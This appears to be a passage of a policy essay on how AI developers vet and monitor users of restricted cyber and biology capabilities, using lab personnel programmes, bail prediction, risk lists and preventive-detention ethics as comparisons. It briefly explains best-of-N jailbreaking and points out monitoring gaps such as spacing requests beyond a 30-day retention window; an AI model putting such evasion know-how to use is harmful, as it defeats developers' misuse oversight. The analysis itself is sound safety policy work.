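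The low refusal rate doesn't show whether the check works. Laboratories put forward only people they want to employ, and people who know they have a disqualifying record may never apply. The check also looks for a short list of recorded facts, none of which may apply to someone planning an attack. The list includes commitment to a mental institution but not seeing a psychiatrist, so Ivins would probably have passed in 2001.

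Laboratories reported no thefts in 2023 or 2024. This is only weakly reassuring, because a microbiologist can grow a large amount of a pathogen from a sample so small that nobody would notice it was gone. In 2023 the programme referred 16 matters to the FBI for possible investigation, and the FBI considered seven of them for criminal investigation.

### Personnel reliability programmes

Some employers keep reviewing staff between formal checks. The US armed forces do this for people who work with nuclear weapons, under a personnel reliability programme. The Select Agent Program has a similar requirement for its most dangerous category, Tier 1, which includes anthrax. In 2024, 52% of the 230 registered institutions were approved for Tier 1 work.

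These institutions must assess each person before granting access and keep assessing them afterward. Staff must report concerns about colleagues, as well as conditions or incidents that could affect their own reliability. The Federal Select Agent Program suggests annual performance and health evaluations, repeated checks of criminal records and visas, and regular reviews of whether each person's duties still require access. The duty reviews allow an institution to withdraw access from someone who no longer needs it without judging that person dangerous.

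A reliability programme can reveal problems that a records check can't, such as drinking, threats or a sudden change in behaviour. But it depends on colleagues to act, and in Ivins's case they failed to. They may hesitate to damage a friend's career over something that is probably harmless, and usually it will be. Suppose that each year 2% of the 8,902 people with active assessments went through a bad period that colleagues ought to report. If every case were reported, there would be about 178 reports a year, and perhaps none of them would involve an attacker for decades.

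The response to a report therefore has to be mild enough that people are willing to make one. The programme's guidance asks institutions to protect those who report concerns and to let staff opt out of Tier 1 work. A scientist going through a divorce could give up access for three months and then return. An access scheme could similarly let an organisation request a pause for one of its users without accusing them of misuse.

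### What AI developers require after approval

An AI developer relies much more on records of use to supervise its users than a laboratory manager does to supervise staff. The manager sees staff every day but can't watch everything they do at the bench, while the developer can examine every request from users it may never meet.

Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models on 9 June 2026. Until then, some organisations had used its models under "zero data retention", in which Anthropic discards requests and answers after processing them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one gets through. Each version on its own might look like an ordinary refused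 request.

By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the retained conversations. A small group of reviewers can open one for a reason such as an automated flag, and each access goes into a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. A patient attacker who asked one revealing question every ten days would therefore never have more than about three on file, unless one caused a flag.

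Human review matters because most flags are false when misuse is rare. The earlier illustration had about 95,000 approved users, of whom two were harmful. If monitoring wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless users in a year, it would produce about 950 false flags. A developer that withdrew access after every flag would cut off hundreds of honest users for each attacker it stopped. Anthropic requires human review of flags by default in its Cyber Verification Program, and keeps most customers of Amazon's Bedrock service out of the programme because Bedrock does not yet support such review.

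The programme limits its higher tiers to 75 and 25 users, which makes supervision easier. Anthropic also advises organisations to divide their staff between tiers, giving Specialized Access only to people whose work is still blocked under Red Team Access, and no access to anyone who does no security work.

The duties in OpenAI's biology terms resemble a reliability programme. For example, an organisation must name someone to oversee access and actively monitor use, and it must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. The terms also suggest separating duties so that no one person holds too much control. The organisation must report any important change to the information in its application, and failing to do so is itself a serious breach.

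These duties have the same weakness as Ivins's medical forms, because an organisation with something to hide decides what to report. They should work better against a rogue employee, whom the organisation has its own reasons to catch. But in a company of three people, the named lead may be the person who most needs watching.

Both developers can withdraw access quickly. OpenAI may suspend or end it without a refund whenever it considers this necessary for safety, or require new evidence for access to continue. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Neither company's published terms for these programmes set an expiry date for approvals, whereas a pathogen researcher must be reassessed at least every three years. A user who has changed employers or stopped doing security work may therefore keep access until somebody notices.

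Revoking access also can't recover what the user has already obtained. When a laboratory removes a suspect employee, it can change the locks, and the Select Agent Program recommends checking the inventory and access records. A developer can close the account, but the user keeps any exploit the model has written. The developer's closest equivalent to an inventory is the record of the user's past requests, which is another reason to retain it.

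### The privacy cost of monitoring

Retained records can expose people who have done nothing wrong. A bank's requests may reveal confidential deals, a law firm's may contain privileged advice, and a drug company's may describe patients' reactions to a medicine. Many such organisations restrict who may see this information. Stolen records from vetted security users could be especially dangerous because they might contain unpatched flaws and working exploits.

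Anthropic's retention rule met resistance from these customers, according to Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. In September 2026, the company announced an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a month after OpenAI had announced a system for monitoring use without retaining customers' data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains how its version works:

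1. The customer stores the records in its own cloud account and can encrypt them with its own keys.
2. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of activity for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or stolen credentials.
3. The systems send any flag to the customer, whose own staff investigate. Nobody at Anthropic has to read the content.

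This suits a large bank that wants to know whether an employee or intruder is misusing its account. Its trained investigators may lawfully read the material, and they know whether an odd request belongs to an authorised test. The bank also has to pay for this work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue.

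Relying on customers to investigate flags is a much weaker safeguard if the organisation itself is dishonest, because a front company would receive the flags about its own misuse. An insider who handles flags could also dismiss those about themselves. The more a developer relies on customers in this way, the more important it is to have vetted them properly. A developer could reduce the risk by requiring a written answer to each serious flag within a fixed time and suspending access if none arrives. The developer would then learn how the customer had resolved the matter without reading the underlying conversations.

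Anthropic planned to make the system broadly available in autumn 2026, and to let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until it was ready. By the company's own reasoning, checking each exchange separately and then discarding it is not enough to catch the most sophisticated misuse. Zero retention gives these customers more privacy, but it makes Anthropic less likely to detect an attack spread over many sessions.

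### How often to check each user

Automated systems can monitor everyone, but a developer has a limited number of people to audit accounts and must choose which accounts they check. *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) showed that, under certain assumptions, checking people in proportion to how likely they are to be the culprit is no better than choosing them at random. The best strategy under those assumptions is to check people in proportion to the square root of that likelihood, so a person who is 100 times as likely as another to be the culprit should be checked only about 10 times as often.

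Let pᵢ be the probability that person i is the culprit and qᵢ the probability that any given check falls on them. If the culprit is person i, it takes 1/qᵢ checks on average to reach them. The average over everyone is:

average number of checks = p₁/q₁ + p₂/q₂ + … + p_N/q_N

Random checking gives each of the N people a qᵢ of 1/N, and the total is N. Checking in proportion to suspicion sets each qᵢ equal to pᵢ, so every term is 1 and the total is again N. The total is lowest when moving a little checking from one person to another can no longer reduce it. Raising qᵢ slightly reduces the total by an amount proportional to pᵢ/qᵢ², so at the minimum this ratio is the same for everyone, which means qᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ.

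Suppose a developer has 1,000 approved users, one of whom is misusing the model. It considers 100 of them suspicious and thinks each is 100 times as likely to be the culprit as any of the other 900. The last column shows what happens if the suspicion is groundless and all 1,000 users are equally likely to be the culprit.

| Method | Share of checks on suspicious users | Average checks if suspicion is right | Average checks if it is groundless |
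|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| In proportion to suspicion | 92% | 1,000 | 9,821 |
| By square root | 53% | 331 | 1,729 |

With proportional checking, auditors find a culprit in the suspicious group after 109 checks on average. But if the culprit is one of the other 900, which has an 8% chance of being true, finding them takes 10,900 checks on average, because the auditors keep returning to the same innocent people. When the suspicion is groundless, proportional checking is almost ten times as slow as random checking. This is a serious risk for developers because they have little evidence about which users are dangerous.

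The square-root rule assumes that there is one culprit, that the probabilities are accurate, and that checking the culprit always exposes them. It also assumes that the culprit can still be caught later and that the checkers keep no record of whom they have cleared. Press relaxed the assumption that a check always exposes the culprit. If two users are equally suspect, but a check on the first is only a quarter as likely to reveal misuse, the first should be checked twice as often. This could apply to customers whose records are harder for a developer to examine.

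Because a developer keeps records, it could check each of the 1,000 users once, starting with the suspicious ones, and find the culprit after about 92 checks on average. However, a past check becomes less informative as people change, so auditors eventually have to recheck users they have cleared. Press's rule is better suited to this kind of repeated audit than to a single sweep.

Meng (2012) objects in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports* that minimising the average number of checks is the wrong aim when there is only one chance to stop someone. An airport has to stop a bomber before the targeted flight, so later checks are no use. In Meng's example, with 880 passengers, 220 available checks and accurate probabilities, the terrorist escapes 75% of the time if the airport checks people at random, 34% under the square-root rule, and 15% if it checks the 220 most suspicious passengers.

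The right method therefore depends on the harm. For misuse that continues over weeks, such as scanning other companies' systems without permission, a developer could audit accounts by the square-root rule and expect to catch the user eventually. For a request whose answer could contribute to a mass-casualty weapon, an audit next month would be too late. The developer should have its reviewers check the highest-risk requests first, and withhold each answer until the review is finished.

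## Finding out whether the vetting works

A developer can learn some of what its approved users do by supervising them, but it can't learn what the applicants it refused would have done. Similarly, a bank that turns down a loan applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because earlier decisions select which outcomes can be observed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces the term to a 2017 paper on bail and warns that the problem can affect any decision that screens people in or out.

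Developers also miss some of the misuse by people they approve. For any one applicant:

recorded misuse = A × M × D

A is 1 if the developer approves the applicant, M is 1 if the applicant would misuse the capability, and D is 1 if the developer would notice the misuse. Otherwise each is 0. The developer records a 1 only when all three are 1, so a recorded 0 could mean that the applicant was harmless, that the developer refused them, or that the developer didn't notice the misuse.

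In the earlier illustration, 20 of 100,000 applicants were harmful and the test caught 90% of them. Suppose monitoring detects one in ten of the harmful people who get through. The developer then has an 82% chance of recording no misuse. A developer that decided each application by coin toss would approve about ten harmful people and still have a 36% chance of recording no misuse.

Records are even less informative about false refusals. The developer in the illustration refused 5,017 people, and without further assumptions, anywhere from none to all of them could be harmless. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) shows how assumptions can narrow such a range. Suppose 1% of approved users with a certain kind of paperwork scan other people's systems without permission. If refused applicants with the same paperwork are between one and five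 times as likely to do so, the rate among them would be between 1% and 5%. But the upper limit of five has to be justified, which is hard when reviewers act on information that isn't in the records, such as a phone call to an employer. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also addresses this problem.

### Lenient and strict judges

American judges decide whether to release defendants before trial by predicting how they would behave. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a formula could predict this better, using cases from New York City. The researchers knew the outcomes only for defendants whom judges had released. But the courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released many more people than others. The defendants released by lenient judges therefore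 included people whom a strict judge would have jailed.

Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, and the strict judge releases 700, of whom 110 miss their court date. The researchers take the lenient judge's 900 and remove the 200 whom the formula ranks as riskiest. Because the lenient judge released the remaining 700, the researchers know how many of them missed court. If 85 did, following the formula would have led to fewer missed court dates than the strict judge's decisions, with the same number of people jailed.

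In New York, the stricter judges jailed about twice as many extra defendants as were needed under the formula for the same reduction in missed court dates. They had jailed many low-risk people along with the risky ones. A developer that tells its reviewers to be stricter after a scandal could similarly end up turning away many low-risk users.

Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated replacing the judges' decisions altogether. The formula could have reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without more missed dates. These larger estimates also assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records.

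A developer could make the same comparison by assigning applications to reviewers at random and recording how often each reviewer approves. It wouldn't have to approve anyone the assigned reviewer would refuse. But it would learn nothing about people every reviewer would turn down, or people the rules exclude, such as individuals who want Anthropic's Red Team Access.

### The patients New York had to move

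Johnnie Baxstrom's prison sentence ended in 1961, but New York kept him at Dannemora, a secure hospital for prisoners with mental illness. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), the US Supreme Court ruled that the state had denied him protections it gave other people facing commitment. New York then moved about 970 patients from its two hospitals for the "criminally insane" to ordinary mental hospitals. The transfers gave researchers a rare chance to see how people the authorities had held as dangerous behaved afterwards.

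Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza, who worked for the state's mental health department, followed the patients. Over four years, about 20% assaulted someone, in or out of hospital, and only about 3% went back to a secure hospital.

Steadman and Cocozza also studied 98 patients who later left hospital. Police arrested 20 of them, and half of the resulting convictions were for public drunkenness, disorderly conduct or vagrancy. The researchers therefore stopped counting arrests and instead counted violence against people, including incidents that had sent a patient back to hospital. By this measure, 14 of the 98 had been violent. Only seven of them had been arrested for it, so relying on arrests alone would have missed half of the violent patients and included many who had not been violent.

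Being under 50 and having a more serious criminal record together predicted the violence fairly well. Of the 36 patients with both, 11 became violent, compared with 3 of the other 62. Detaining all 36 would have prevented most of the violence, but 25 of them did not become violent. Including the three violent patients it missed, the rule would have produced 28 mistakes, compared with 14 from releasing everyone. It would probably be less accurate for new patients, because Steadman and Cocozza derived it from the same 98 people they tested it on.

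The study is good evidence that New York was holding many people who were no longer dangerous, but weaker evidence that the original predictions were wrong. The patients were middle-aged and had spent an average of 14 years in secure hospitals, so some may have been dangerous when they arrived and grown out of it. The felony defendants whom Steadman and Cocozza studied next were younger, averaging 31. Hospital staff had also chosen which patients to release, so the 98 may have been safer than the rest.

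AI developers will get similar opportunities when they lift restrictions. A developer that opens a gated capability to everyone can check what previously refused applicants do with it. Their behaviour would still be an imperfect guide, because a capability safe enough to release may no longer be much use to an attacker, and some refused applicants will have moved to another company's model.

### Chicago's list

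In March 2013, Chicago's police department put 426 people on a Strategic Subjects List of those at highest risk of involvement in gun violence. A formula scored people by their links to homicide victims, based on who had been arrested with whom, and police officials adjusted the results. District commanders then decided how to respond. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated whether the list reduced violence.

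The department would not choose at random whom to list, so the researchers compared listed people with a weighted group of similar people who weren't on the list. Over the following year, listed people were no less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide. Only three of the city's 405 homicide victims were on the list.

Police were 2.88 times as likely to arrest a listed person for a shooting as someone in the matched group, but this estimate rests on nine arrests among listed people and five in the matched group. The department told the researchers that officers had looked through the list for suspects after shootings, so the extra arrests may have come from police solving more of the shootings listed people committed, rather than from listed people committing more.

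Homicides across the city fell by about 3.9 a month after the list appeared. But when Saunders and colleagues repeated the analysis with false starting dates, up to six months before the list existed, they found falls of 4.1 to 6.3 a month, so the decline had begun earlier. A developer whose misuse reports drop after it introduces vetting should run the same check before crediting the vetting.

The evaluation doesn't show that a risk list can never reduce violence. Commanders got almost no guidance on what to do with the names, and in 33 of the 48 management presentations the researchers observed, nobody mentioned the list. The formula may have been too weak, or the police may have done too little with the list. To be able to tell these explanations apart, a developer should decide in advance what staff will do about each kind of flag, and record whether they did it.

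### Tests a developer could run

A developer could learn about the people it refuses by admitting a random half of the applicants who narrowly fail and supervising them closely. It would also have to watch a group of ordinary approved users equally closely, since extra scrutiny alone can raise the number of people caught, as it may have done in Chicago. If both groups misused the capability about equally often, the entry standard would probably be too strict. The trial wouldn't show how applicants who are clearly unsuitable would behave, and people who know they are being supervised may behave better. It would suit lower tiers such as Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, but nobody should run it with a capability that could help one person kill thousands.

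Measuring rare misuse also requires very large trials. If a developer admits n people and finds no misuse, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. A trial of 1,000 borderline applicants with no incidents would therefore be consistent with a rate of 300 in 100,000, which is 30 times the limit in the earlier calculation with supervision. To bring the upper estimate down to that limit, the developer would have to admit 30,000 people, find no misuse, and be certain of detecting any that occurred.

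The next table shows how many people a developer would need in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that one group's misuse rate is half the other's.

| Higher rate | Lower rate | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | about 2,300 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | about 23,500 |
| 20 in 100,000 | 10 in 100,000 | about 235,000 |

If monitoring catches only half of the misuse, these numbers double. A programme with several thousand users could study unauthorised scanning if 1% or 2% of them did it, but it could not measure catastrophic misuse this way.

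Other tests don't require any misuse to have occurred. In a blind double review, two reviewers judge the same files without seeing each other's decisions. Suppose each refuses 50 of 1,000 applicants and they agree on 930 files. They would agree on about 905 if both refused people at random. Of the 85 applicants whom at least one reviewer refused, only 15 were refused by both, so most refusals depended on the reviewer. A few hundred to a thousand files are enough to reveal a problem this large. High agreement would be less informative, since two reviewers can share the same mistaken belief about who is dangerous.

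Overturned refusals reveal some of the mistakes. A developer should count successful reapplications as well as appeals, particularly since Anthropic encourages unsuccessful applicants to reapply. Some reversals will reflect new evidence rather than an error by the first reviewer. Others may be errors themselves, because a reversal doesn't prove that the applicant is harmless. Many people give up after a refusal, so a low number of reversals doesn't prove that the vetting is accurate. To check, the developer could have new reviewers re-examine a random sample of unchallenged refusals.

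False approvals are easiest to study with test applications, in which independent testers, with the developer's permission, apply under invented identities. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has tested the licensing of radioactive materials this way. In 2007, its investigators obtained a licence for an invented company within 28 days, then altered it so that they could buy far more material than the original allowed. GAO later applied for three more invented companies and got a licence for one. Three attempts are too few to establish a success rate, but even one success is enough to expose a flaw worth fixing.

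If a developer rejected all 20 fake applications in a test, the true pass rate for similar fakes could still be as high as about 14%. If it rejected all 300 in a larger test, that upper estimate would drop to about 1%. The result would still apply only to the kinds of deception the testers tried, which can include a front company but not a real microbiologist with a clean record and a hidden grievance.

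Testers who get in could also simulate attacks on systems set up for the purpose, to measure how much misuse the monitoring catches. If 30 of 50 attacks were detected, the detection rate would be about 60%, with a 95% interval of 46% to 72%. The developer could then estimate that for every three incidents detected, there were roughly five in total, or more if real attackers hide better than testers do.

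### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

Anthropic gives detailed entry criteria and target review times for its Cyber Verification Program. The programme page doesn't give the number of applications, approvals or refusals, actual waiting times, or the number of approved users Anthropic has caught misusing their access.

The closest figure to an approval count is the roughly 200 organisations in Project Glasswing. The newer members come from more than 15 countries, according to Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations*. The membership total doesn't give a refusal rate without the number of organisations that wanted access and didn't get it. The round numbers OpenAI gave in April described the intended size of its cyber programme, so they don't show how many people applied, or how often OpenAI refused them or reversed a refusal.

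In October, Anthropic listed reasons why an organisation might not get access, including that its main business is outside defence, that it is hard to verify, that a government could compel it to hand over access, and that it works mainly for military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Publishing the number of refusals for each reason would show whether Anthropic mostly turns away organisations it distrusts or organisations it can't check.

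Anthropic's general statistics on bans and appeals don't show whether the vetting works, because they cover accounts across its services, and a ban is a different decision from refusing access to a tier.

Anthropic's statement that it had found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose the 200 Glasswing organisations had 30 users each. Even if Anthropic's monitoring caught everything, finding no misuse among those 6,000 people would be compatible with a misuse rate of 50 in 100,000 people, five times the limit in the supervised illustration. The monitoring probably doesn't catch everything, since the company needed an outside tip to discover its contractors' unauthorised use of Mythos Preview.

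A useful annual report would give the number of confirmed misuse cases in each tier, along with the counts of applications, approvals and reversals needed to check for bias. It would also separate cases the developer found from those outsiders reported, since a high share of outside reports would suggest that the monitoring misses a lot. Developers have a fair reason to withhold some details, such as which fake documents got past their reviewers, but they could give those to an independent auditor and publish how many test applications succeeded.

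## Whether a prediction can justify refusing someone

In the illustration with 100,000 applicants, the developer refused 4,999 people who would have done no harm. A calculation can show that refusing them prevents more harm than it causes, but not whether the developer wronged them. Lawyers and philosophers have mostly debated this question about prison, where many think it wrong to restrict people for what they might do. Yet governments routinely refuse licences to people who have never hurt anyone, and few people object.

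### The presumption of harmlessness

Around 1980, a working party of the Howard League, a British prison reform charity, considered when a court may imprison someone for longer than their crime deserves to protect the public. Its report, *Dangerousness and Criminal Justice* (Floud and Young, 1981), found that every method of predicting dangerousness had a high margin of error, which made protective imprisonment more unjust. The report started from what is now called the presumption of harmlessness, which holds that the state should presume people have no harmful intentions, just as a court presumes a defendant is innocent until proven guilty.

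Floud and Young thought an offender could lose this protection. They thought that if either the offender or the public has to bear some risk, it can be fair to move it onto the offender, provided that the offender threatens grave harm, is at fault, has caused or risked grave harm before, and can't be dealt with in a less restrictive way. They also thought detention could be justified even if the prisoner would not have reoffended, as long as the court was right about the kind of person it was dealing with.

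Bottoms and Brownsword (1982), in *Dangerousness Debate After the Floud Report*, tested these conditions on quarantine. Someone with a deadly infectious disease is not at fault, yet most people think the state may isolate them, so fault can't be essential. They preferred an approach based on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's theory of rights, in which only a competing right can override an individual's right. Detention certainly takes away the prisoner's freedom, while the harm to potential victims is only possible, so the prisoner's right normally takes priority. The only exception is what they called a "vivid danger", which depends on how serious the expected harm is, how soon and how often it would happen, and how certain it is.

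Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner took up the presumption again in *Preventive Justice* (2014), after governments had introduced many new preventive powers, particularly against terrorism. They accept that the state has a duty to protect people from harm, but argue that it must also treat them as responsible agents who can choose how to act. In the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Pre-crime and pre-punishment*, Zedner borrows the phrase "window of moral opportunity" for the time when a person can still decide to do right. Detaining people before they have done anything takes that opportunity away, even from those who would have decided well.

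In *Preventive Justice and the Presumption of Innocence*, Ferzan (2014) looks for a form of prevention that avoids this objection. If a man points a gun at you and says he is going to kill you, he can't complain when you stop him, even if he might have missed or changed his mind. Ferzan argues that the state may likewise restrain someone who intends harm and has already acted on that intention. A prediction alone is not enough, because the restraint must be based on a choice the person has made.

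Hardly any of the 4,999 refused applicants would meet these tests. They have not caused grave harm or taken a step toward it, and the danger from each of them is not vivid. A developer that applied the standards for detention could refuse a user it had caught trying to extract malware from a model, but not an unknown applicant with little documentation. Current vetted access is therefore defensible only if refusing someone a capability needs less justification than detaining them.

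### England's sentences for public protection

England and Wales tried prediction on a large scale with imprisonment for public protection (IPP). Parliament created the sentence in 2003, courts used it from April 2005, and Parliament abolished it in December 2012. IPP prisoners served a minimum term as punishment and then stayed in prison until the Parole Board agreed to release them. The authorities could recall them after release.

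The Court of Appeal's *Jay Jermaine Davis v R* (2026) explains how the sentence worked before July 2008. Courts had to assess the dangerousness of anyone convicted of one of 153 offences (65 violent and 88 sexual, according to the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies). If an adult already had a conviction for any offence on the list, the court had to assume that the person was dangerous unless this would be unreasonable. With this rule, Parliament came close to reversing the presumption of harmlessness. If the court found the person dangerous and the new offence carried a maximum of ten years or more, the judge had to impose an indeterminate sentence.

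The number of never-released IPP prisoners rose from 24 in June 2005 to 4,461 three years later, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Offender management* (2026). In 2008 Parliament removed the assumption of dangerousness, gave judges discretion, and generally limited the sentence to crimes that deserved a minimum term of at least two years. The number of never-released prisoners still reached 6,078 in June 2012. In all, 8,711 people received the sentence, according to the criminal justice writer Webster. That is more than 1,100 a year. Floud had estimated that the working party's proposals would have produced about 140 protective sentences in 1978, a figure that Bottoms and Brownsword considered unsubstantiated.

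Jay Davis was 19 when he received a sentence with a minimum term of about eight months in October 2006. He first left prison in 2021. The authorities recalled him, released him again in June 2025 and recalled him again that August. In 2026 the Court of Appeal replaced his sentence with one of 18 months. *Flaw in the IPP system* (Rozenberg, 2026) describes Niki Haycock, whose offences were never eligible for an IPP sentence. He spent nearly 18 years longer in custody than he would have under a lawful sentence before anyone corrected the mistake.

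Part of the problem was that the prisoners had to prove they were not dangerous. To persuade the Parole Board, many needed to complete courses that their prisons did not offer. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that it had been arbitrary to hold three such prisoners beyond their minimum terms without access to the courses.

Abolition did not help people already serving the sentence. On 31 March 2026, 896 of them had never been released and another 1,433 were back in prison after a recall, according to Beyond the Vote (2026). By the end of September, the number never released had fallen to 832. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister blocks hundreds more criminals from sentencing changes* (2026) calls the sentence an injustice and promises to end it during the current Parliament. The Howard League welcomed the promise. Forty-five years earlier, its working party had recommended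 keeping protective sentences for a small number of offenders.

Some IPP prisoners would presumably have committed serious crimes if they had been released on time, but we can't count them because they were detained. The history therefore doesn't prove that every protective sentence is wrong. It does show how a power meant for exceptional cases can be used on thousands of people when the law presumes they are dangerous, gives officials no discretion and leaves it to the people restricted to get the restriction lifted.

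A developer can make milder versions of these mistakes. Vetted access also assumes danger, in that it blocks the capability until the applicant provides reassurance. If the developer asks for a track record that people can build only by using the capability, a refused applicant is somewhat like a prisoner waiting for a course that doesn't exist.

### The argument from licensing

In *Licensing Parents* (1980), the philosopher Hugh LaFollette argued that society may require a licence for an activity if it can harm others, doing it safely requires competence, and there is a moderately reliable test for that competence. Driving and medicine meet these conditions. LaFollette argued that raising children does too, because bad parents can do terrible damage. He proposed refusing a licence to people who would abuse or neglect a child, and accepted that some good parents would fail the test. Medical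 licensing also excludes some people who would have been good doctors, sometimes after years of study, and we think protecting patients justifies this.

One can reject licences for parents and still accept the three conditions for less intimate activities, because having children is among the most personal things people do. Many readers go further and take the conclusion about parents as a sign that something is wrong with the argument itself.

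Vetted access clearly meets the condition about harm, as long as the capability is dangerous and attackers can't easily get it elsewhere. The condition about competence fits less well. A driving test checks whether someone can drive, and most bad drivers aren't trying to hit people, whereas developers worry mainly about users who are both competent and malicious. Competence still matters for accidents, as when an inexperienced tester runs an exploit that crashes a hospital's computers. That could justify asking for a certificate, but only to prevent accidents.

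Some licences do depend on character. To get a firearm certificate in Great Britain, an applicant must satisfy the police that they are fit to be trusted with a gun, have a good reason for owning one, and would not endanger the public. Developers apply a similar test, which also covers the applicant's need and likely conduct. Gun licensing is a useful precedent for making access to dangerous tools depend on an official judgement about the person, but it doesn't show that the judgement is accurate. A country that sees little public benefit in private guns can also tolerate many mistaken refusals. Developers can tolerate fewer, because they want as many defenders as possible to have their tools.

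Moderate reliability is the hardest condition to meet. An examiner can watch a candidate drive, but nobody can watch an applicant use a capability they don't yet have. Harmful applicants are also rare, which makes a refusal more likely to be mistaken. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people who take a driving test are unsafe, and the test is as accurate as the one in the illustration, failing 90% of unsafe drivers and 5% of safe ones. It fails 270 unsafe drivers and 35 safe ones, so about one in nine people who fail is safe. In the illustration, more than 99% of the people refused were harmless. LaFollette's phrase "moderately reliable" does not distinguish between these cases.

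He might reply that many mistakes are acceptable when the harm being prevented is grave enough. That is fair for a capability that could help someone start a pandemic. For ordinary penetration testing, a developer would have to show that its check prevents enough harm to justify so many mistakes, and no developer has published the evidence needed.

Licensing also has features that make its mistakes less serious. Everyone who wants to drive must take the test, so being asked to take it is no insult. Candidates know what the examiner will look for, and those who fail can practise and try again. A vetting scheme with these features can be as legitimate as licensing in more respects than one that decides on unexplained suspicion.

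### Taking away liberty and withholding a tool

In *Risks, Rights, Statistics and Compulsory Measures*, Meyerson (2009) explains why detention and licensing might call for different standards. We let governments set a minimum driving age and make airline pilots retire at a certain age, although many of the people affected would be safe. Meyerson thinks the state may weigh the burden on those people against the benefit to everyone else. But she argues that such weighing is wrong when the state would mistakenly take away someone's liberty or privacy, single people out by a characteristic such as race, or treat people who could choose to behave well as though they had no choice.

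The two approaches lead to very different thresholds. The jurist William Blackstone suggested that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. If so, a court that balanced the two errors should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 91%, and would have to free a defendant who is 80% likely to be guilty. The approval rule for vetted access has the same form, but its limit in the supervised illustration was about 1 in 10,000, so the developer would turn away an applicant who is 99.9% likely to be harmless.

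Meyerson rejects using such sums to justify detention. Some scholars argue that releasing a dangerous person by mistake is worse than confining a harmless one, because the victims suffer more. She replies that the state itself commits an injustice when it confines a harmless person, whereas a crime by someone it failed to detain is a harm done by a third party. In her view, the state's duty not to wrong people comes before its duty to protect them from others.

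This reasoning leads to a different result for vetted access. A developer that gives an attacker a working exploit contributes to the attack rather than merely failing to prevent it, so here its duty not to contribute to harm favours caution. The applicant is also asking for help, and people usually have a weaker claim to help than to being left alone. The attacker still makes the final choice, so the developer is not responsible in the same way. But the difference between supplying a tool and leaving someone free is a stronger reason for a lower standard for refusal than the fact that prison is worse than a refused application.

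Duff (2013), in *Who Must Presume Whom to Be Innocent of What?*, also partly supports treating the two differently. Duff thinks there are many presumptions of innocence, which protect people from various kinds of coercion both in and outside the courtroom. They rest on the trust that citizens owe one another. If I stop doing business with a man because I believe he is a criminal, I may be treating him badly, but I have not violated such a presumption. His neighbours may violate one if they exclude him from "ordinary civic amenities" as though he were guilty.

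So it matters whether a gated capability is more like a private business relationship or a service that people need to take part in ordinary life. Today it is mostly like a private business relationship, since few people need to write exploits. But some security professionals do, and public models refuse much of their work. If a testing firm with access can examine a client's system in two days and a firm without it needs ten, the second firm will struggle to win contracts. The two firms competed on equal terms before the tool existed, so the second is now worse off than if nobody had invented it, which is a much greater loss than being denied a favour.

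The owner can't claim a right to every advantage a competitor has. Small firms often lose business to better-equipped ones, and Meyerson's pilots lose their jobs altogether. But every pilot who lives long enough reaches the retirement age, so the rule burdens the whole profession, whereas a refusal burdens one firm while its rivals get access. If the leading developers rely on similar evidence, they may all refuse the same firm, and it will have nowhere else to apply.

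Some measures also fall between detention and a licence. Under Britain's former control orders, which Ferzan describes, the Home Secretary could restrict what a terrorism suspect owned, where they worked and whom they met. An order could damage a career more than losing access to an AI model would, but it could also impose just one fairly mild restriction. The justification required should therefore depend on what the person loses. Refusing a hobbyist needs little justification. Refusing a firm that depends on the capability needs good evidence that the check works, and withdrawing access from a firm that has built its services around the capability probably needs more.

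A developer can also reduce the loss to an applicant it refuses. Floud's condition that there be no less restrictive way to deal with someone makes as much sense here as it does for prisoners. A company that can't get Mythos 5.2 directly may still be able to use it inside Claude Security to find flaws in its own code. That doesn't help a firm that tests other people's systems, but it would give many applicants most of what they need.

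### Judging one person by statistics about others

Another objection applies even when little is at stake. The developer treats an applicant according to how people with similar characteristics behave on average, and the applicant may reply that they should be judged as an individual.

Lawyers have explored this question with an example by Charles Nesson, which Meyerson retells. A witness sees 25 identically dressed prisoners in a yard. One hides in a shed while the other 24 kill a guard, and then he rejoins the group. If one of the 25 is charged at random, there is a 96% chance that he is guilty. Yet most people think it would be wrong to convict him on this evidence. They would accept a conviction if an eyewitness had identified him and he had a motive, even if the probability of guilt was still 96%.

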